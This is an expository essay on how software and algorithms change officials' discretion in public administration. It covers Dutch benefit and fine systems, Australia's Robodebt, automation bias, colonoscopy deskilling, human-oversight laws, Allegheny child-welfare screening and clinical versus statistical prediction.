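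Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, Dutch criminal law covered speeding, and several people could consider each case. A police officer who stopped a car might give only a warning if the driver seemed likely to heed it. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor could offer a different amount or drop the case. Otherwise, a judge decided. All of them could ask why the driver had been speeding, whether it was a first offence, and whether anyone had been in danger.

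In 1990 the government moved these offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system to process them. A camera now photographs the licence plate, police staff enter the data, and the computer of a central collection agency sends out the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law does not permit this. Drivers can still appeal to the prosecutor, who is then the first person to consider the case, but few do. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

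In both stories, it is hard to say how much the computer itself was responsible for. The Dutch legislature passed a detailed statute in each case, and a clerk applying the 1990 traffic law by hand would have had no more room for judgement than the machine. Bovens and Zouridis think software creates pressure for detailed rules, which in turn make it easier to write more software. A law of the form "if this, then that" is easier to convert into code than one that lists interests for an official to weigh. They also note that ministers and politicians approved the new regulations and IT budgets one at a time, without ever explicitly debating whether they wanted the result.

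Automation had benefits. With software making the decisions, no official looks out of the window to see who has come by car, and Bovens and Zouridis consider this type of agency the high point of Weber's impersonal administration. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson at comparable agencies, which found that decisions were legally much better when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors came from systems that covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on them too heavily, a form of automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that a screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three types.

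### What a statute leaves to the programmer

An agency that has removed discretion from its officials still has to interpret the law. For example, the designers of the Dutch student finance system had to turn the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected the interpretation they chose. An officer who misreads a rule affects only their own applicants, but a program applies the same mistake to everyone in the same position until someone successfully challenges it.

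Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), with case studies of Dutch child benefit and income tax. In 2014 computers made 77 per cent of the decisions on child benefit, which had just under 2 million claimants. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year, leaving more than a million to officials. Anyone who programs such a system has to settle at least five matters that the statute may leave open: what its terms mean, what happens if nobody acts, what to do about missing data, which cases count as exceptions, and who must prove that a result is wrong.

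A definition has to be exact enough for a computer to apply. The housing officer could look at a box room and decide whether it was a bedroom, but the programmer has to decide for every box room in advance, perhaps by floor area. The choice becomes harder when agencies share data. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies reuse one another's records even without a shared definition, if the data mean approximately the same thing. Governments also sometimes change the legal definition to match the data. For instance, if the grants agency takes its income figures from the tax office, it will want both laws to define income the same way, even though a sensible definition for taxing parents may be a poor guide to what they can spend on a student.

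Defaults determine what happens to people who do nothing. In Dutch child benefit, they mostly help families. When parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Bank receives the municipality's records and prepares an application for the parents to check. The benefit rises automatically after a second child and also changes when a child turns 6 or 12. But parents receive the decision behind a later change only if they ask for it, so they may not notice a mistake. Defaults can also harm people. If the housing program treats a blank answer about bedrooms as "enough bedrooms", a family that skips the question loses its points for crowding.

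When data are missing, a program can stop, prompt the applicant for them, pass the case to an official or fill the gap with an estimate. The Social Insurance Bank passes a case to an official when, for example, a child was born abroad and the database does not contain enough information. This takes staff time. An estimate takes the agency almost no work, but if it is wrong, the person it concerns bears the loss.

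Exceptions are difficult because the programmer has to anticipate them, and it is easy to forget a case such as a missing traffic sign. An agency may also know of a valid interpretation of the law but find it too complicated or expensive to code. The Dutch tax authority uses fraud-risk rules to select the returns that officials examine, so the software largely determines which returns get human judgement. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses for unjust results that nobody foresaw. These clauses let people tell the agency about circumstances that the algorithm does not cover.

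Someone also has to find and prove errors. Both systems in the 2020 study rely on citizens to check the records and report mistakes, though the procedure for correcting them does not always work well. If an agency withdraws a decision that the system has stored as a two-digit code, its staff may be unable to delete the code and can only add a note that the decision was wrong. The tax authority's income figure also enters a national database, and other agencies use it to decide who gets means-tested benefits, so one wrong figure can lead to several wrong decisions by agencies that did not make the original mistake.

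It can be hard even to find out what the program's rules are. In both cases, programmers had added to old software for years, and IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the system. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies publish their decision trees online, so that citizens could check them and challenge the choices they contain in court. Doing so for these systems would have taken a great deal of work.

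The 2020 study also found that the people who make such choices had gained discretion since 2002. After several expensive failures with very large systems, Dutch agencies turned to small teams that make frequent minor changes. The agency that collects traffic fines houses a group of developers in a separate building within walking distance of its main operations, and lets them propose applications and improvements. Data analysts, a newer group with considerable discretion, search the records for patterns that show, for example, which unpaid fines are worth sending to a debt collector. Formally, managers and ministers still approve every change, but a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into failed IT projects suggested that political control over the specialists was quite limited.

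### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm one of these choices can do. In 2015 the government began using software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) explains that the program compared each person's benefits with their past tax returns. Tax returns give income for the whole year, but the benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The program therefore averaged the yearly income across fortnights, in effect assuming that people had earned the same amount in each one.

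Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13 without earning anything. The tax record shows A$26,000. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program finds earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight in which the person correctly reported none. Take some simple invented rates to see the effect: the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person had no earnings, was entitled to A$500 and received A$500. If the person had really earned A$1,000, the correct benefit would have been

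500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. These overpayments add up to a debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging is harmless for people with a steady wage but inaccurate for people who move in and out of work, who presumably make up a large share of those who claim benefit for only part of a year. As a proxy for fortnightly earnings, the average was least accurate for many of the people the government used it on. The government also had a better record for most of them, because claimants had reported their earnings when they claimed.

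According to Considine and colleagues, the program calculated the debts and the notices went out with no human oversight. An official who compared the two records might have noticed 13 fortnights in a row without earnings, suspected that the person had been out of work, and asked for payslips. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to produce documents showing that their original reports were correct, sometimes years later. The notices gave few details of the calculation, and people who wanted to dispute a debt often faced long waits when they contacted the department. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink, the government's benefits service, took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother.

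In *Fearful and forceless*, a critical article on the aftermath, Jones reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of about A$4,000 each. People paid less than the government demanded. The Federal Court ruled that the scheme was unlawful. The government settled a class action by those affected in 2020 and agreed to pay further compensation in 2025.

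A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, examined the scheme. Led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, it reported on 7 July 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* notes that the Royal Commission also proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In a sealed section of the report, Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024, the NACC declined to investigate, arguing that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions or provide redress. It later took up the case.

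The NACC published its findings in March 2026. Its *Media Releases* name two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC found no corrupt conduct, as its legislation defines it, by the other four. They included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports. The NACC referred no one to prosecutors because, according to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), there was not enough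 admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court could not use key admissions that people had made during the investigation.

Robodebt only partly fits the idea of a system-level bureaucracy. The software made the decisions, and a person became involved mainly when somebody objected. But the anti-corruption findings concern what senior officials told colleagues and an investigator, not how programmers translated a law. Averaging is a single division that any clerk could do. Treating its result as evidence of a debt was a policy choice, which the computer made easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers who look for discretion among software designers could overlook the managers and ministers who told them what to build.

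Reform has been slow. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, says that the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the Australian government risked repeating Robodebt. The centre called for compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent supervisor. The Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting the public on a framework in January 2025 but had not said when it would publish a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision, explain its basis and guarantee a review on request. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

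### Does automation reduce discretion at the front line?

No staff met the people who received Robodebt notices, so there was no frontline discretion left to measure. The dispute over frontline discretion is about agencies where staff still visit or interview people but use software to reach a decision. Some research suggests that it moves or survives there, and some claim that software can even enlarge it.

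The law or the agency can take discretion away even from staff who still see people. The Australian government uses a tool to set the level of home support for older people, Tin Tức reports. The Centre for Public Integrity says the tool regularly underestimates what they need, and assessors are not allowed to correct the result even if they can see that it is wrong. These assessors have less power to override the computer than Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s, who could at least reject its proposal.

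Dutch food and product safety inspectors, who visit slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms, had more freedom. In 2018 their agency was introducing a system called INSPECT. An inspector entered observations, and the system produced a verdict on whether the business had complied, and sometimes a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed the inspectors that autumn to test whether such a system reduces the discretion they feel they have and so changes how they enforce the law. They used complete responses from 549 of 1,153 inspectors, but only 82 of the 549 worked with INSPECT.

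As de Boer and Raaphorst expected, inspectors who used INSPECT were more "legal" in style, meaning that they applied rules more strictly and put more stress on sanctions. Unexpectedly, they were also more "accommodating", which here means taking account of what others think, such as how fellow inspectors apply a protocol. INSPECT made no clear difference to how far inspectors explained the rules or weighed mitigating circumstances. Inspectors who used it felt they had slightly less discretion, but this did not explain the differences in their style.

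The abstract says the study found no evidence that automation curtails discretion, which is an odd summary because inspectors with INSPECT perceived less discretion than those without it. The difference was small and uncertain. The reported correlation implies a gap of about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale before any controls. With a control for how strongly inspectors felt bound to obey rules, the p-value was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for the accommodating style also missed that threshold. The measure was rather indirect because it came from one question, which asked whether the agency's intervention policy felt like "a harness in which I cannot easily move" and did not mention the software. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. The minister cancelled the system in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management. The survey is some evidence that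 discretion does not simply disappear when software is introduced, but it does not support the claim that software enlarges it.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, make the bolder argument that artificial intelligence redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation. In their account, software takes over routine work, which leaves frontline staff more time for difficult cases, while managers get records and alerts that let them supervise more closely. In principle, both discretion and accountability could then increase. The paper is conceptual and collects no new data, so its diagram of both increasing together illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

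Their examples do show that frontline staff can keep their discretion. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a program flags possible irregularities in public purchasing, and civil servants assess the alerts. Danish job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment, which caseworkers can accept or reject. In two Swedish municipalities, software suggests decisions on social assistance, and caseworkers make the final decision if, for instance, the data in an application are inconsistent. One of the two, Malmö, used the time it saved to meet clients more often. Mowshowitz had expected such savings to lead to heavier caseloads, so Malmö is evidence against his forecast, but only weak evidence because it is a single municipality.

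In all three countries, the agency chose to use the program for advice and leave the decision to a person. The Dutch traffic law and the Australian care tool resulted from the opposite choice. The technology may not differ much between these cases, and what staff can do with a result depends largely on whether the agency lets them override it. Goldsmith and Yang's account of managers is less reassuring for frontline staff. They describe how Brazil's environmental police moved from patrols based on officers' own judgement to work guided by data and GPS, which commanders could follow officer by officer on a digital dashboard. Officers who know that a superior can see every departure from the recommended course may well depart from it less often, even if their formal discretion is unchanged.

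Officials also keep some discretion that their superiors cannot see. A housing officer who thinks a family deserves a flat can leave the box room off the form, and the program will award the extra points. Zouridis and colleagues accept that officials who enter the data can still influence the result, and cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar of how Dutch officials allocated subsidies. Jorna and Wagenaar found that computerisation had concealed discretion without removing it. The system recorded what each official decided but not how much judgement had gone into it, so a manager who relied on those records could easily have concluded that the officials were only applying the rules.

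## What happens to the judgement of people who stay in the process

Danish caseworkers may reject a computer's prediction, and Dutch food inspectors could set aside a program's result with a supervisor's permission. Many laws now require agencies to keep a person in this position. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy texts from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer must be able to override the program, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information.

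These policies assume that a reviewer who is free to override a program will do so in the right cases. But the reviewer may trust the program too much, reject its advice for bad reasons, lose the skill needed to check it, or decide that objecting is not worth the trouble.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, even when a person has all the evidence. Suppose the housing program only proposes offers and an officer approves them. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the family with the damp wall because the program has not flagged them. She makes an error of commission if she approves the offer to the man living alone although a letter in his file shows his landlord has withdrawn the notice to quit.

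Police officers have made errors of commission with facial recognition. Green cites a study by Fussey and Murray (2020) of a live system in London, where officers judged the computer's matches correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. The London figure shows how much officers trusted the matches, but not whether they would have identified people better without the system.

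Training people and explicitly telling them to verify the output does not eliminate automation bias, according to research that Green reviews. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and seeing how a model works may make people worse at spotting its mistakes. A program can also influence people who do not simply defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A judge could therefore reject a particular score and still be led by it to see the case mainly as a question of risk.

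People also make the opposite mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. Researchers have studied automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle discover the truth, and have found aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best method is often wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase reliance on the computer, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Whether an official trusts a program too much or too little therefore probably depends a good deal on the job.

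### Following advice selectively

Officials may follow a program's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they hold about a group of people. This is called selective adherence. It can be harder to notice than automation bias because an official who does it may override the program often, and so seem to be thinking independently.

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Judges do not have to follow it. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release people and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to use the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Alex Albright's 2019 study of the state found this happened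 because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

Only the overrides look like selective adherence, since a difference between counties could arise even if every judge treated all defendants alike. Judges also know things about a case that the score leaves out, so defendants with the same score may differ in ways that matter, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from stereotypes. Such differences less plausibly explain why the gap widened, unless the defendants themselves changed when the scores were introduced.

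People use advice selectively even when no computer is involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly lenient and tended to discount one that was mistakenly severe.

### Loss of practice

Someone who relies on a program may become worse at the part of the work that it does. Mowshowitz feared that moral judgement might atrophy in this way, but such a loss is easier to measure in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual indicator of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software marks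 suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

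If the doctors did lose skill, the software may be less useful than it seems. In the months after its introduction, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software, about 3 percentage points more than without it, but both rates were below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before. Randomised trials usually compare examinations with and without the software, so they could overstate its benefit if the doctors working without it have already come to depend on it.

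However, both rates would also be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences between the patients.

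The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell the furthest. Those initial rates may have been partly luck, as the shrinkage formula would predict, but this explains the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, but they were rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

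A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used detection software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, this group's rate was about the same in the last phase as in the first.

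The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may become less attentive during the period they use it and recover after they stop. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a small lasting decline, but probably not one as large as the Polish fall. The trial provides weaker evidence about the beginners, because some did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, and their extra practice, up to two years of it, could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions, according to the research team's published reply to letters about it.

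In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a fall in unaided performance is necessarily a loss. They distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from "skill reallocation", a gradual change in what people practise. A doctor who leaves some of the searching to the software might expose more of the bowel wall or think harder about what to do with a growth. This is plausible, but the Polish figures show no sign of a benefit, because detection with the software was no higher than before hospitals introduced it. The letter recommends regular work with the software switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Hospitals would need both if they expect doctors to notice when the software is wrong.

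### Workarounds and helplessness

The Polish doctors could examine the bowel themselves when the software was off, but other workers cannot do their jobs without the computer. In *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom*, computer security specialists Bratus and Shubina (2015) describe what can happen when the computer fails. Their main example comes from a case study by Wears and Cook, which emergency doctors documented at their hospital.

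A critically ill patient arrived in an emergency department, and a nurse went to fetch drugs from an automated dispenser. The screen showed "Printer not available", the keyboard did not respond, and the drawers stayed shut. After a failed software upgrade two weeks earlier, staff had repeatedly switched a safety feature on and off, which apparently flooded the network with messages on the day of the incident. The hospital kept a sealed cart of drugs for patients in cardiac arrest in case of mechanical breakdowns. This patient was not yet in cardiac arrest, and the cart did not contain the drugs that could prevent it. Staff found some of those drugs on top of another dispenser, a runner brought the rest from the pharmacy, and the patient improved.

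Some people at the hospital concluded that the system was safe because the staff had coped and nobody had been harmed. The nurses concluded that it was unsafe and began to hoard drugs, which defeated one of the dispenser's main purposes, controlling the stock. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety objections during the planning, but they were not on the formal planning team, and the planners had treated them as obstructive.

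Bratus and Shubina argue that an organisation can shift discretion to neighbouring tasks but cannot simply eliminate it, because someone has to deal with the cases that the designers did not foresee. Nurses had used their judgement to choose and fetch drugs, but after the dispenser arrived they used some of it to decide which drugs to keep in a private store. That is probably a worse use of their judgement, because colleagues may not know where the drugs are and nobody checks the expiry dates. The official records would also make the dispenser look more reliable than it was. Dutch subsidy officials also kept discretion that the computer did not record, but the nurses had to break a rule to keep theirs.

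A workaround also takes effort, because the worker has to notice that the program's procedure does not fit the case, work out what to do instead, and find a way to do it. Bratus and Shubina illustrate this with Joe Bugajski, a data specialist who went to hospital in 2009 with severe breathing problems. By his account, staff asked for his medical history 11 times and typed it into the system, but nobody read his allergist's detailed report. One intensive care nurse spent more than an hour correcting his records and argued with doctors and the pharmacy on his behalf. Most other staff followed the prompts on their laptops and perhaps did not realise anything was wrong. This is one patient's recollection, and hospitals without computers also ask patients the same question repeatedly, but the nurse's efforts show how much work an exception can require.

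Some rules leave no room for a workaround, or make it too risky. Bratus and Shubina argue that people become helpless when they clearly see that they should bend a rule but cannot, and that computers are "great teachers of helplessness". This resembles what psychologists call learned helplessness, in which people stop trying, even when they could succeed, after repeatedly finding that their actions make no difference. An official who has tried and failed several times to correct a wrong result may examine the next one less carefully. If the agency later introduces an override button, she may not use it.

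Bratus and Shubina also argue that an official who refuses a deserving applicant because the program requires it can feel that she is only following a rule, and so feel less guilt than if she had made the decision herself. Green cites research that automation can weaken people's sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. Bratus and Shubina support their argument with examples and do not measure helplessness or guilt. Several of their examples are about people who refused to give up. People who gave up may be more common and leave fewer stories behind, but finding out would require following the same workers over time.

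### Oversight as a justification

These difficulties matter more if an agency uses its human reviewers to justify the program. Green argues that oversight rules can do harm this way. A legislator or court may doubt that a program is accurate or fair enough for an important decision, but accept it because a person will have the final say. If that person cannot reliably correct the program, the rule has only made a justified doubt easier to ignore.

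Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court acknowledged that the score was imperfect, required a list of concerns to accompany it, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may only support the sentence a judge would have passed anyway. The court could answer that a score might reasonably tip a close case and make no difference in others, including this one. But it would then need evidence that judges can tell which cases are close, and Green finds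 little reason to think they can.

Oversight also affects who gets the blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen the system. Austria's public employment service argued in a similar way about a program that helps decide what support job seekers receive. It praised the program as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the result as only a "second opinion". An agency that argues this way can take credit for the program's successes and blame caseworkers for its errors.

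Green also thinks the task itself may be unreasonable. Agencies often adopt programs because formulas tend to predict better than people do, then ask the same people to judge whether each prediction is right. He would require agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval after public review before using it. But his conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms depends on the studies he reviews, many of which are experiments with invented cases. He mentions in half a sentence an evaluation which found that staff had overridden many real errors.

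### The child-welfare screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues carried out that evaluation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which hotline reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to estimate the risk that a child will later be removed from home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It combines the two estimates into a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, which a screener can reject only with a supervisor's approval.

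The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. Some database queries, for example, had returned zeros for things that had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener had seen. They used data on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. No ethics board would let researchers show false scores in real cases of suspected abuse, so the fault gave them an unusual opportunity.

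The screeners did take notice of the tool. They recommended about 45 per cent of cases for investigation both before and after it arrived, but chose different cases. Among cases whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share recommended for investigation rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Part of this rise may reflect pressure to agree, because a screener who rejects the label has to convince a supervisor and may worry about the consequences if the child is later hurt. The study cannot separate this pressure from the influence of the score itself.

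The screeners still used some judgement of their own when the displayed score was wrong. They sent 66 per cent of the cases with a mandatory label for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and only about 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

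The later investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Social workers visited the families and decided whether to offer services. Among investigated cases in the same band of scores, they offered services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15 per cent of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not find the racial pattern that researchers had found among judges. After screeners began using the tool, they sent slightly fewer cases involving Black children to investigation and slightly more involving white children.

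These results are encouraging but limited. Most of the wrongly labelled cases still went to investigation, so many families may have had an unnecessary visit from a social worker. Except at the highest scores, the screeners corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates. They may have thought it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly. That choice is defensible, but it gives families little protection against false alarms. Many of the errors were small. Because the study was retrospective, it could not test what helped the screeners notice them.

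In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data, not if the model misjudged a child despite having correct data. The screeners showed that they could make up for missing or false inputs, which is easier than improving on a sound prediction.

### When people can catch errors

This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between Green and De-Arteaga. Many of the studies Green reviews test whether people can tell when a working model will be wrong about the future. Someone with much the same information as the model, and less ability to combine it, is unlikely to do this consistently. In Allegheny County, the screeners could hear the call and look up the family's records. When the tool counted no previous reports and the records showed several, they only had to notice that something was missing, not predict better than the model.

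An independent source of information is therefore probably the most important condition, provided that people have time to use it. The colonoscopy doctor has one too, since the whole bowel wall is on the screen, but it helps her only if she keeps searching between the software's marks. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when they used detection software.

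How an agency presents a result can also matter. The Allegheny tool showed only a score, without reasons or the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the original records. Green mentions a promising method in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the program's suggestion. An officer who has already picked the family with the damp wall would at least have to notice that the program's suggestion is different. However, the method takes longer, and she may still accept the suggestion.

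Staff also need the authority to act on what they notice, which the Australian care assessors lacked. The Allegheny screeners could override the tool, and they rejected about a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

An agency cannot measure the quality of its oversight by counting overrides. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed warns that if people agree with a program too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. American judges override recommendations often enough to pass that test easily, but many of their overrides seem to have made matters worse. If an agency set a target for the number of overrides, reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. The agency would learn more by checking a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations against later outcomes, as De-Arteaga and colleagues were partly able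 to do.

The Allegheny screeners' judgement depended partly on experience that later staff may not have. They had learned to decide without a score and knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after August 2016, when the tool was introduced, would do as well, and suggest that they may need special training in using other sources. The study ended 16 months after the tool's introduction, when many of the screeners could still remember working without it.

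## The case for deciding by formula

The Allegheny screeners were useful because they could see information that the tool had missed. A reviewer without that advantage may only make a sound prediction worse, and some psychologists and economists have concluded that organisations should then let the formula decide. They argue that formulas predict better than experts and treat like cases alike. For fisheries managers, agreeing on a formula beforehand also makes a painful decision harder to put off.

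### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the argument about accuracy in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Psychologists often have to predict things like whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. With the clinical method, an expert looks at the information and forms an opinion. With the statistical method, someone enters the information into an equation or table based on how earlier cases turned out. Both methods can use the same information, including an interviewer's impressions, and differ only in how they combine it.

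Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared statistical predictions with those of experts. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better. Critics often objected that statistics describe groups, while clinicians treat individuals. But a clinician who understands individuals better should make more correct predictions over a hundred patients, and the studies had counted correct predictions. Half a century later, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), the psychologist William Grove judged that Meehl's conclusion had held up well.

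*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties. (Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the experts' share at no more than 5 per cent.) More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. When the two are about equally accurate, the formula is the better choice if it is cheaper, which it usually is. But these results do not support the common claim that formulas nearly always win.

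Experts seem to be good at collecting information but less good at combining it into one decision (Kuncel, 2013). In studies of hiring, formula scores correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, while experts' overall judgements correlated at 0.28. On this evidence, the housing officer should keep visiting applicants and recording how damp their walls are, but let a formula combine the information.

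A formula can predict better than an expert and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' ratings of prisoners had a correlation of at most 0.06 with the prisoners' behaviour after release. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, but that accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

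Meehl also allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and a friend knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the formula. But an expert who is free to make such exceptions may make them when they aren't justified, so the case for keeping an override depends on how often people use it correctly.

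### Judges and bail

The Pennsylvania figures cover only prisoners who got parole, so nobody can say how the others would have behaved. The same data are missing when an American judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. If the judge jails someone whom a formula would have released, no one finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

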